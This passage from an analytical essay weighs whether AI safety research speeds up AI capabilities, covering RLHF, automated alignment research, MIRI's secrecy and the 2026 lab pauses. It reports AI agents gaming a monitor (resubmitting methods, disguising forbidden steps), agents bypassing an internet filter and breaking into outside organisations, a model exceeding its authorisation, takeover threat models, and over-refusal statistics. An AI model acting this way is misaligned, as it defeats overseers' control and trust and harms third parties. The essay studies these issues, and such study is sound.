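Some evidence supports the objection about refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.77. Refusing harmless requests makes a model less useful to customers.

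*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) offers weaker evidence of a positive tax. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a specialised version of a Chinese model, gave unsafe answers 11.67% of the time even when nobody was trying to trick it, far more often than comparable models did. The paper suggests that specialised skills had taken up capacity the model needed for safety. But this is one model, and its developer may have put less effort into safety training.

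The third objection is the most important, because the tax on today's products matters less than the tax on systems that could cause a catastrophe. AE Studio accepted the distinction and replied that methods that moved developers towards safe advanced AI would still be valuable if they also made systems more capable. It called the idea of a negative tax "fairly speculative and optimistic".

A negative alignment tax is also a capabilities externality. AE Studio thinks this is worth accepting because companies will build more powerful AI in any case. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo blames this kind of reasoning for erasing the boundary between alignment and capabilities research. He says the field came to accept almost any argument about good consequences as a reason to build AI systems or work with the companies that do. The disagreement depends partly on whether others would make the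 same advances anyway, and partly on whether methods that improve chatbots will also control much stronger systems. RLHF's record so far supports AE Studio's view on adoption but doesn't show that the method will keep working on stronger systems.

### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

AE Studio had surveyed alignment researchers in early 2024. It posted an open call on LessWrong for an anonymous online questionnaire and offered to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each researcher who completed it. About 125 people took part. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, give the wording of two statements that respondents rated on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

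- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." About 70% disagreed somewhat or strongly.
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." About 65% disagreed somewhat or strongly.

AE Studio later described the respondents as more than one hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, which may be slightly generous. It made donations for 93 eligible respondents, defined as those currently grant-funded, although it stopped donating before the survey closed. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, most respondents were under 30, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Some of those who named an employer worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, but none worked at Google DeepMind. One commenter suspected that the sample was more junior than the word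 "researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so a person can reject the first statement and still oppose work that would speed up AI by a month. Two respondents also complained that the questions were unclear. AE Studio interprets the results to mean that researchers think capabilities are advancing too fast for alignment work to add much, but neither statement is about that.

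More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Most alignment researchers in early 2024 seem not to have considered work that overlaps with capabilities taboo, but respondents expected their colleagues to object to it much more than those colleagues did.

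## Using AI systems to do alignment research

RLHF made models more useful as a side effect of making them do what people asked. Automated alignment research overlaps with capabilities research from the start, because it requires AI systems that are good at machine learning research, which a company can also use to build stronger models.

In 2022, OpenAI set out a plan to build an AI system that was better than people at alignment research and give it the harder problems. Its researchers did not claim to know how to align AI systems of unlimited strength. The plan seemed achievable to them because checking research is usually easier than producing it, and because the system would need a fairly narrow range of skills. They conceded that even the weakest model able to help might be too dangerous to use unless it was already aligned.

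In July 2023 OpenAI turned the plan into a programme called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The company promised the programme a fifth of the compute it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

Leike moved to Anthropic, where work on the idea resumed. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes a model to remove failures such as sycophancy and political bias, with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), which Leike co-wrote, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they did better than human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that models already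 help to build their successors, so alignment research needs similar help to keep up.

### A chain of models

Sam Marks of Anthropic reduced the plan to an induction in the comments on *What just happened?*. For simplicity he assumed that developers build models in separate generations, AI-1, AI-2 and so on. Two things then have to be true of every generation *N*:

1. AI-*N* does not succeed in taking over.
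2. AI-*N* helps its developers enough to make both conditions true of AI-(*N*+1).

The second condition requires a model that is good enough at the work and does not sabotage it.

The reason the first condition holds will change as models improve. Marks thinks today's models don't take over because they can't. Later, whether they do will depend on how well people have secured their computers against attack, how good the model's safeguards are, and whether the model is inclined to take over at all. Developers will also need different kinds of help. Marks expects much of it to be loosely defined tasks that nobody can score reliably, such as investigating an incident and writing a broadly accurate report on it.

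Critics mainly doubt that developers could tell if a model in the chain was misaligned. Richard Ngo replied to Marks that a company has no solid signal of how close a takeover is, so it can go on believing that the plan works until the takeover happens. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, makes a more detailed version of the argument. It focuses on research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developers then build the next model in the false belief that it is aligned. The paper sets aside sabotage by a model, and cases where nobody finds a way to align the next model, in which the developers at least know that they have failed.

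The chance of avoiding serious errors over many generations depends heavily on how many errors developers catch. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 5% chance of a serious error. If developers never catch one, the chance that ten generations pass without an error is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they catch and repair four out of five, the chance of an unrepaired error falls to 1% per generation, and the chance of having none in ten generations rises to about 90%. Developers cannot measure their catch rate directly because they don't know how many errors they missed. They can estimate it by planting errors and counting how many their reviewers find, but a capable model's own errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

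People already do little of the checking themselves. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week, and about 50 of these reach a human. Anthropic could hardly do otherwise with so many agents, but its confidence in them therefore rests largely on other AI systems.

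Ngo would replace Marks's first condition with a stricter one, that a model should not gain more power for its own ends than people gain from deploying it. He compares the developers to a British governor of India, who kept control of a far larger population only while it stayed divided. Copies of one model might coordinate much more easily, and Ngo thinks Anthropic increases the danger by giving every copy of Claude the same strong persona. He guesses that Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude has already subverted part of the company's computing infrastructure. He offers no evidence of this, and his condition would be hard to measure.

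### Ten failures and five automated researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well Claude can do one kind of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude look for training methods to reduce ten faults in small open models, most with two to four billion parameters. The report has a bolder title on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

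Seven of the faults were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, overconfidence and giving in to jailbreaks. The other three were power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material that the model is processing). The agents worked on one fault at a time:

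1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five researcher agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it.
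5. The agent posted its results and code where the other four could read them, then began again, for up to 48 hours.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks by geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, although the ordinary average would be 33%. If it closes 25% on the third, it scores 40%. Using the geometric mean stops an agent from concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

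A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's results in school mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This rule would not have excluded a method that made the model more capable, so the experiment does not show whether the methods had a capabilities externality.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

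### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight safety researchers, each given up to eight hours, supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. They had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. A Claude researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 the people earned.

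Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their methods without seeing how they performed, and the team ran them without revisions. Claude's agents made roughly 150 scored attempts and could learn from each one. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a bell curve, the top score would be more than two and a half standard deviations too high. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both kept the model's abilities intact and scored above zero, so the human results were easy to beat.

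For deception, the size of Claude's lead over human researchers depends heavily on the comparison. Claude closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The company takes this as support for having Claude find promising methods and people refine them.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs a human idea as a starting point and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But even the runs that chose their own direction drew on human ideas, because every run began with a survey of human research and mostly stayed close to it. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a technique published in 2023. Claude was mainly good at quickly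 refining known methods, useful work that takes up much of a human researcher's time.

A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents imitated the format of the benchmark or disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the confirmed cheating affected a reported method. But the 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught. The monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, and the monitor relied partly on agents writing down their intentions, which Anthropic warns later models may not do.

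The part of the study closest to Marks's induction used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best attempt closed 65% of the gap on simulated conversations designed to provoke the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples.

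That is a striking result for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was working towards the same test that produced the score. Anthropic's normal training also has to cover far more than ten faults. The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an Epoch AI index. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through the large amounts of reinforcement learning that a commercial model receives on other tasks.

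### One skill with two uses

Planning an experiment, writing training code and judging the results take the same skills whether the aim is a more honest model or a more capable one. In the August experiment, only the benchmarks and a few rules made the work alignment research. Someone who replaced the deception tests with mathematics tests could run much the same loop, and Anthropic has published the code. The loop might not produce important capability gains, though, since many of those appear only in training runs far longer than 30 minutes.

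The team's findings about how to organise AI research agents are just as general, and a capabilities team could use them as readily as a safety team. In a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from about 23% to 17% when agents could not read each other's results, and from about 29% to 21% without an initial literature survey. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run, so these results are only suggestive.

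Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that making models better at alignment research is obviously very similar to making them better at capabilities research. He expects this work to speed up AI self-improvement far more than its supporters think. He writes that if it had existed a few years ago, it could easily have produced reasoning models.

His objection applies more strongly to some of this work than to the rest. Chen and colleagues built their system around Claude, an existing model, so they added little to what it could already do. A laboratory that trained Claude to be a better alignment researcher would change the model itself, and anyone who used that model for capabilities research would benefit.

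### Tasks that are hard to score

Supporters of automation reply that AI systems will become good at capabilities research whatever safety teams do. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the answer, and capabilities researchers can usually check whether a model has become faster or more accurate. It is much harder to score an argument that an oversight method will still work on a model smarter than its supervisors. Left alone, companies will probably automate capabilities research first, and AI will become good at the most difficult alignment work only if someone deliberately invests in it.

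Marks thinks that AI already speeds up tasks with checkable answers much more than investigations of how AI systems behave. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that, with their own method, alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities. Some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes.

What matters is the ratio between the two speed-ups. Without AI's help, researchers who produce *r* safety results a year will have *rT* when dangerous AI arrives in *T* years. Suppose AI makes safety research *a* times as fast and capabilities research *c* times as fast. The number of results each year rises to *ar*, the time left shrinks to *T*/*c*, and the total becomes *rT* × *a*/*c*. The table starts from 20 results a year and ten years:

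| Safety research | Capabilities research | Results before dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | No faster | 200 |
| Twice as fast | Twice as fast | 200 |
| Three times as fast | Twice as fast | 300 |
| Twice as fast | Three times as fast | 133 |

Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, denies in *rohinmshah's Shortform* that his company's plan is to have AI do the alignment work. He says its safety paper mostly just points out, among its background assumptions, that faster safety work could match faster capabilities work. If AI doubles the speed of both, however, safety researchers are no better placed than they would have been without its help, and governments have half as long to pass laws and agree on treaties.

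The need for deliberate investment is a good argument for work on problems that are hard to score, but a weaker one for the August experiment, which took on faults that already had benchmarks. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests how work on measurable problems could help with the rest. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight, on how training generalises and on detecting models that hide their aims, which would give people better tools for evaluating the less measurable research.

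Investment in hard-to-score tasks also advances capabilities. Companies want to train models on these tasks for commercial reasons, and Ngo thinks that learning to grade them may be the next big bottleneck in capabilities. He expects most of the resulting methods to work well enough to produce training data for current models but not well enough to supervise much stronger ones. If he is right, even the investment that supporters recommend could raise *c* more than *a*.

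### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has begun to publish an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, at which Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

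Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI judge work AI produced carries risk. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be explained by rating errors, but the exact level is less reliable.

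The share of work that Claude leads also differs from the speed at which the company makes progress. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI accelerates and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If Claude did 26% of the work ten times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the company would move about 1.3 times as fast. Even if that 26% took no time at all, the company would move only 1.35 times as fast. But if Claude's help made 90% of the work 2.25 times as fast, the overall pace would double. The index can't distinguish between these cases because it measures who does the work, not how long it takes.

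The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit. Claude writes code faster than people can review it, and review now holds up the rest of the work. In September 2026 the company also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The best score on a public benchmark for reproducing published research rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that such results don't show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

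A modest speed-up could still matter a lot if it compounds. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build and makes research 20% faster. If the next generation requires 10% more work, it takes 11 months, and if the pattern continues, each generation takes less time than the one before. If the next generation requires 30% more work, it takes 13 months, and progress slows even though AI is helping. The outcome depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder, which the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure.

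In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. For research done mainly by AI, the share was about 12%. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers both estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on people's expertise than on compute. The higher share for AI-driven research suggests that Anthropic is automating safety work at least as readily as its other research. But the other 88% of that compute went to other work, so most of the pressure to automate AI research at Anthropic probably comes from outside its safety teams.

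## Withheld research and paused training

Some researchers and companies have tried to avoid speeding up AI by withholding results or pausing training. These measures delay progress only until somebody else publishes the same idea or a rival reaches the same point in training.

### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. MIRI would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

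MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, that would be easier to understand and align. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He expected most outsiders to see no practical use in the work, and wrote that its algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon.

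He wanted to keep it private anyway because nobody could tell which ideas would turn out to matter, and he gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower bound for each result. If a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This helps engineers who need a guaranteed limit on errors, but it doesn't make computers faster. If alignment theory turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI ought to publish it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort photographs by itself, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. If alignment theory turned out to be like that, it might give capabilities researchers new ideas five or ten years later.

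Soares granted that this danger shrinks if very capable AI is close, since capabilities researchers would then have little time to develop MIRI's ideas. But his colleagues disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if very capable AI arrived soon.

He also had a psychological reason. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely.

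Soares expected the policy to reduce feedback from outsiders and make it harder for MIRI to attract and assess recruits and to raise money from donors who could not see its work. He still predicted that, on balance, it would significantly speed up MIRI's own research.

That gain did not produce the results MIRI had hoped for. In its *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported limited progress on the new research directions and said its research leaders were looking for more promising ones. By 2024 it had turned mainly to policy and public communication. MIRI's assessment was of the research, not the secrecy, and outsiders can hardly tell how much the secrecy affected the results because they never saw most of the work. Sam Marks of Anthropic, commenting on *What just happened?*, says that keeping research secret holds back scientific progress. That may have happened at MIRI, but the problem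 may also have been too hard for a small group whether or not it published.

The policy probably gave the world very little extra time. Deep learning advanced without new foundations, and Soares himself wrote that machine learning researchers had no use for MIRI's earlier theories. One of these was logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. MIRI had checked even this for dangers before releasing it. The policy is best understood as a precaution in case MIRI made an important discovery, which, as far as outsiders know, it never did.

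### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose a bakery makes 23 trays of 12 rolls and sells 150 rolls, and a model is asked how many are left. If it has to answer immediately, it must do the whole calculation before it writes anything. If it first writes "23 × 12 = 276", it can then subtract 150 from that number to get 126.

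Google researchers published the method in January 2022. Their largest model solved 18% of a set of school mathematics problems when the prompt included eight example problems with only their answers, and 57% when the examples also included the reasoning.

A few enthusiasts already knew the trick. Ngo understands that a pseudonymous researcher called Janus knew of it more than a year before it became mainstream, and did not publicise it widely because she worried about accelerating capabilities. Another researcher pressed EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built openly available language models, to keep quiet about it. EleutherAI never had a rule of releasing everything, and it delayed or withheld some other findings for similar reasons.

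Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper, which is roughly the longest delay that silence about using the trick on GPT-3 could have caused. The actual delay was probably much shorter, because Google published the method without anyone at EleutherAI revealing it. The person who argued for silence at EleutherAI, and who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team when it built WebGPT, now says it is unclear whether the silence made a difference and is not sure about doing it again.

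This doubt is reasonable because the Google paper found that the method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and few people could use such a model in 2020 or 2021. OpenAI also took until September 2024, 32 months after the paper, to release its reasoning model o1. An earlier paper might have led to o1 somewhat sooner, but o1 also depended on stronger models and better training methods. EleutherAI did not delay those by staying silent.

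Keeping quiet also harmed safety. Matuschak points out that a year and a half after GPT-3 became available, people found it was much more capable than they had thought. He takes this as a sign that testing before release may not reliably reveal what a model can do. Anyone who knew about chain-of-thought prompting and said nothing left testers and governments underestimating GPT-3.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano argues that, at a given level of capability, people are safer relying on systems that reason in text than on larger models, because they can read the steps and have more ways to intervene. If he is right, a researcher who withholds a method for building such systems may push developers towards bigger and more opaque models. He concedes that progress on these systems also attracts more investment to machine learning in general.

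Christiano has also said that a neglected method becomes "dry tinder", because investment later surges and companies quickly make all the easy gains. This is an overhang argument, a warning that room for fast progress builds up while development is held back. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used such arguments to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would keep progress slow. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". His reply weakens the dry tinder argument, but Christiano's point about readable reasoning does not depend on that argument.

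### Credit for work nobody did

Ngo cites MIRI and Janus as examples of integrity, and observes that the people who made these sacrifices were outsiders with few resources. Their lack of resources also limits how much delay such sacrifices can cause, because someone with little money and no large models can withhold an idea but cannot stop a training run.

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed why language models needed somewhere to write down their thoughts and how to build harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. The group also thought it understood why models were bad at acting as agents and how to improve them. These ideas looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them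 and returned to the theory of agents composed of other agents.

Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued these ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and getting funding. He later specified that he was describing 2023 to 2025, and that the group has had more money and grown fairly fast since 2026. Its earlier difficulties may also have had other causes, since theoretical research groups often struggle for money.

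His other example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left over his concerns and then warned the public about AI. Kulveit argues that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined, and that hardly anyone would then have listened to him. In such cases, someone who joins and later leaves has more influence than someone who stays away.

Another commenter objected that this reasoning ignores what is at stake. He said he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job but would much rather not die. Kulveit answered that the beliefs of most people in such a position gradually shift until the well-paid work seems harmless or even helpful, so they don't consciously trade lives for money. He would therefore rather change the incentives than rely on people to make repeated sacrifices.

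Ngo thinks communities can learn to reward restraint, for example by noticing who turned down a job at a laboratory. He expects communities that do this to achieve more in the long run. He accepts that such a community might have to stay small and leave out people who cannot sustain the sacrifice. He also admits that his own audience and savings came partly from working at OpenAI.

Some circles already give this kind of credit. Oliver Habryka says that in his, having worked at a leading AI company considerably damages a person's reputation. For private events, he is much more likely to invite Scott Garrabrant, a theorist who has stayed away from the labs, than a former lab employee. But such invitations do not replace a salary, and another participant complained that in the wider field it is usually impossible to tell people who turned down a lab job from people who could not get one.

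One commenter proposed a way for researchers to withhold an idea and still prove later that they had it first. A researcher would write the idea down and publish the document's hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can read the idea from the hash, but once someone else has published the idea, the researcher can release the document and anyone can check that it produces the same string.

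A published hash would not prove that the idea was any good at the time. One person who considered publishing hashes said that demonstrating a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, which are hardly worth the effort if nobody will use it. A researcher could also publish hundreds of hashes and reveal only the successful guesses, so anyone judging the record would need to see the failures too. And a hash cannot show whether the researcher kept quiet out of concern for the world or never got round to the work.

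Another participant suggested penalising harm instead, much as governments tax pollution. This would avoid having to reward everyone who claims to have done nothing, but it would still require estimating how much each piece of work sped up AI. Christiano and Habryka could not agree on such an estimate for ChatGPT.

### The pauses of 2026

Laboratories can do more than individual researchers because they control the training runs. When OpenAI delayed the scaling-law paper and Anthropic held back Claude, they limited what the public saw, but both companies kept building models. In the summer of 2026, they stopped some of their training.

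OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 7 August it paused any internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, that did not meet stricter security controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

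Anthropic disclosed a similar problem at the end of July, when it said its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

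OpenAI paused again in September, this time more broadly. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

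On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving a finished model keeps it from customers, but the company can still study the model and use what it learned from building it.

Both companies said these pauses were mainly for repairing safeguards, and in the summer they restarted within weeks. The repairs may have been valuable, though the new incident came just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The pauses gave alignment researchers elsewhere little extra time. A two-week stop can delay later models by two weeks at most, and by less if engineers use the time to prepare the next run or new chips arrive in the meantime.

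### Pausing alone and pausing together

A pause by one laboratory delays dangerous AI only by its lead over the next laboratory. Suppose laboratory A would build a dangerous model in week 20, B in week 24 and C in week 30. The table shows when the first such model appears if some of them pause for 12 weeks and the others continue.

| Who pauses | First dangerous model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Week 20 (A) | None |
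| B only | Week 20 (A) | None |
| A only | Week 24 (B) | 4 weeks |
| A and B | Week 30 (C) | 10 weeks |
| A, B and C | Week 32 (A) | 12 weeks |

B achieves nothing by pausing alone, but if A has already paused, B adds six weeks by joining. So B could truthfully say that its own pause would be pointless and still be the company whose participation matters most. A loses its lead if it pauses alone but keeps it if all three pause, so it has much more reason to pause if it can trust the others to pause too.

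The table leaves out how rivals react. They might slow down, as OpenAI probably would if Anthropic paused, or they might speed up by winning over the leader's customers and staff. If a laboratory can make up half of the lost time after it restarts, a pause by all three delays the first dangerous model by only six weeks.

During the training pause that OpenAI began in September, customers could still get new frontier models from its rivals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The releases don't show that either company sped up, because both must have done most of the work on these models before the pause.

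The effort to coordinate had begun before that pause. Staff of many companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and in his essay of 12 September Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

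The companies agreed first to let evaluators in, which is the least burdensome step for them because evaluators can work inside a company without slowing it down. Evaluators might also make a later agreement to stop training easier to trust, since they could confirm that a rival had stopped. But if they find a problem, there will be no extra time to address it unless they or someone else can halt the training.

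On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China. These measures could help the two governments manage an accident, but they don't limit how fast anyone may train a model.

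PauseAI, a campaign group, wants international agreements that restrict compute through the supply chain, with ways to verify and enforce the limits. This is more practical than policing ideas, because a government can count chips and data centres but cannot tell who is withholding a new training method. Marks favours requiring laboratories to spend a substantial share of their compute on research that they make public. If the share were the same for every laboratory, all of them would slow down but keep their relative positions.

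Some people who worry about AI still oppose an early pause. Carl Shulman, a former MIRI researcher, argues in a passage Ngo quotes that a willingness to pause will have far more effect later, and that a voluntary pause now may use up the chance to pause then. A commenter on Ngo's post also considers the last months before the dangerous point the most valuable, and thinks faster early progress can be worthwhile if it leaves less room for a sudden jump later.

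Shulman's argument assumes that each pause makes the next one less likely. OpenAI followed a two-week pause in August with a broader one in September, which is slight evidence against that assumption. A long pause that let competitors overtake OpenAI might still make it less likely to pause again. Shulman's argument is also weaker in 2026 than it would have been in 2020, because models that can break into other organisations are not weak, early-stage models.

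Ngo is sceptical of Shulman's objection but has a different worry about coordination. He can easily imagine politicians passing a law in the name of pausing AI that in practice lets only the president's favourite laboratory continue, or hands all development to the military. That laboratory could go slowly without fear of being overtaken at home, but nobody else could make it slow down.

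## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to judge the net effect

In all seven cases, people who wanted safer AI did something that could also change how fast AI advanced. The size of the effects and the quality of the evidence vary greatly.

| Case | Safety aim | Route into capabilities | Evidence of a speed-up | Replaceability | Safety benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws and GPT-3 | Forecast AI progress and get models strong enough to study | Showing what to build | Good inside OpenAI, mixed elsewhere | High for the formulas, moderate for GPT-3 | Some advance warning, and models that later safety work needed |
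| RLHF and ChatGPT | Get models to do what people want | Making models usable | Strong, though estimates of its size vary widely | Moderate | Better everyday behaviour, and realistic failures to study |
| Anthropic | Study frontier models and set an example | Skilled people, competition and credibility | Strong since 2024 | Moderate, because strong rivals existed | Research on large models, and policies that rivals copied |
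| Interpretability | See what happens inside models | Showing what to build | Good for an influence on two designs, weak for any effect on leading models | Fairly high | Scientific insight, with little practical effect so far |
| Safety benchmarks | Measure safety | Credibility, when general progress passes for safety | Good for the overlap, none for a speed-up | High | Newer tests that a model cannot pass through ability alone |
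| Automated alignment research | Keep safety research in step with AI | Showing how to automate research | Mostly argument so far | High, because companies automate research anyway | Methods that reduced ten known faults in small models |
| Withheld research and pauses | Avoid speeding up AI | None, since the aim was delay | No speed-up, and weak evidence of a delay | High, because others published or kept building | Time to repair safeguards |

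The largest speed-up came from Amodei's team, which was deliberately trying to build a stronger model and probably brought models like GPT-3 forward by a year or two. RLHF, which its inventors wanted to work well enough to be useful, probably sped up progress by a few weeks to several months. The discovery of induction heads, which came from an attempt to understand attention, sped up progress by a few weeks at most.

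This pattern partly supports Paul Christiano's general argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He expects the incidental capability gains from safety research to be a small part of all progress, because safety researchers are few, are not trying to speed things up, and work in a field where each additional person adds less, but he says the details of a particular case can overturn this. His argument fits interpretability well but does not apply to GPT-3, where the safety researchers were trying to make the model more capable.

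### Four routes

Safety work advanced capabilities by showing other people what to build, making models usable, moving skilled people between laboratories, and giving companies credibility.

The first two leave a record in papers and products. For example, Fu and colleagues cited the induction-heads paper, and raters compared models with and without RLHF. A researcher who fills in a checklist about a paper's effect on capabilities has a fair chance of noticing such effects. But no checklist for a paper would have covered Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind, which may have done more to start DeepMind's work on language models than anything OpenAI published.

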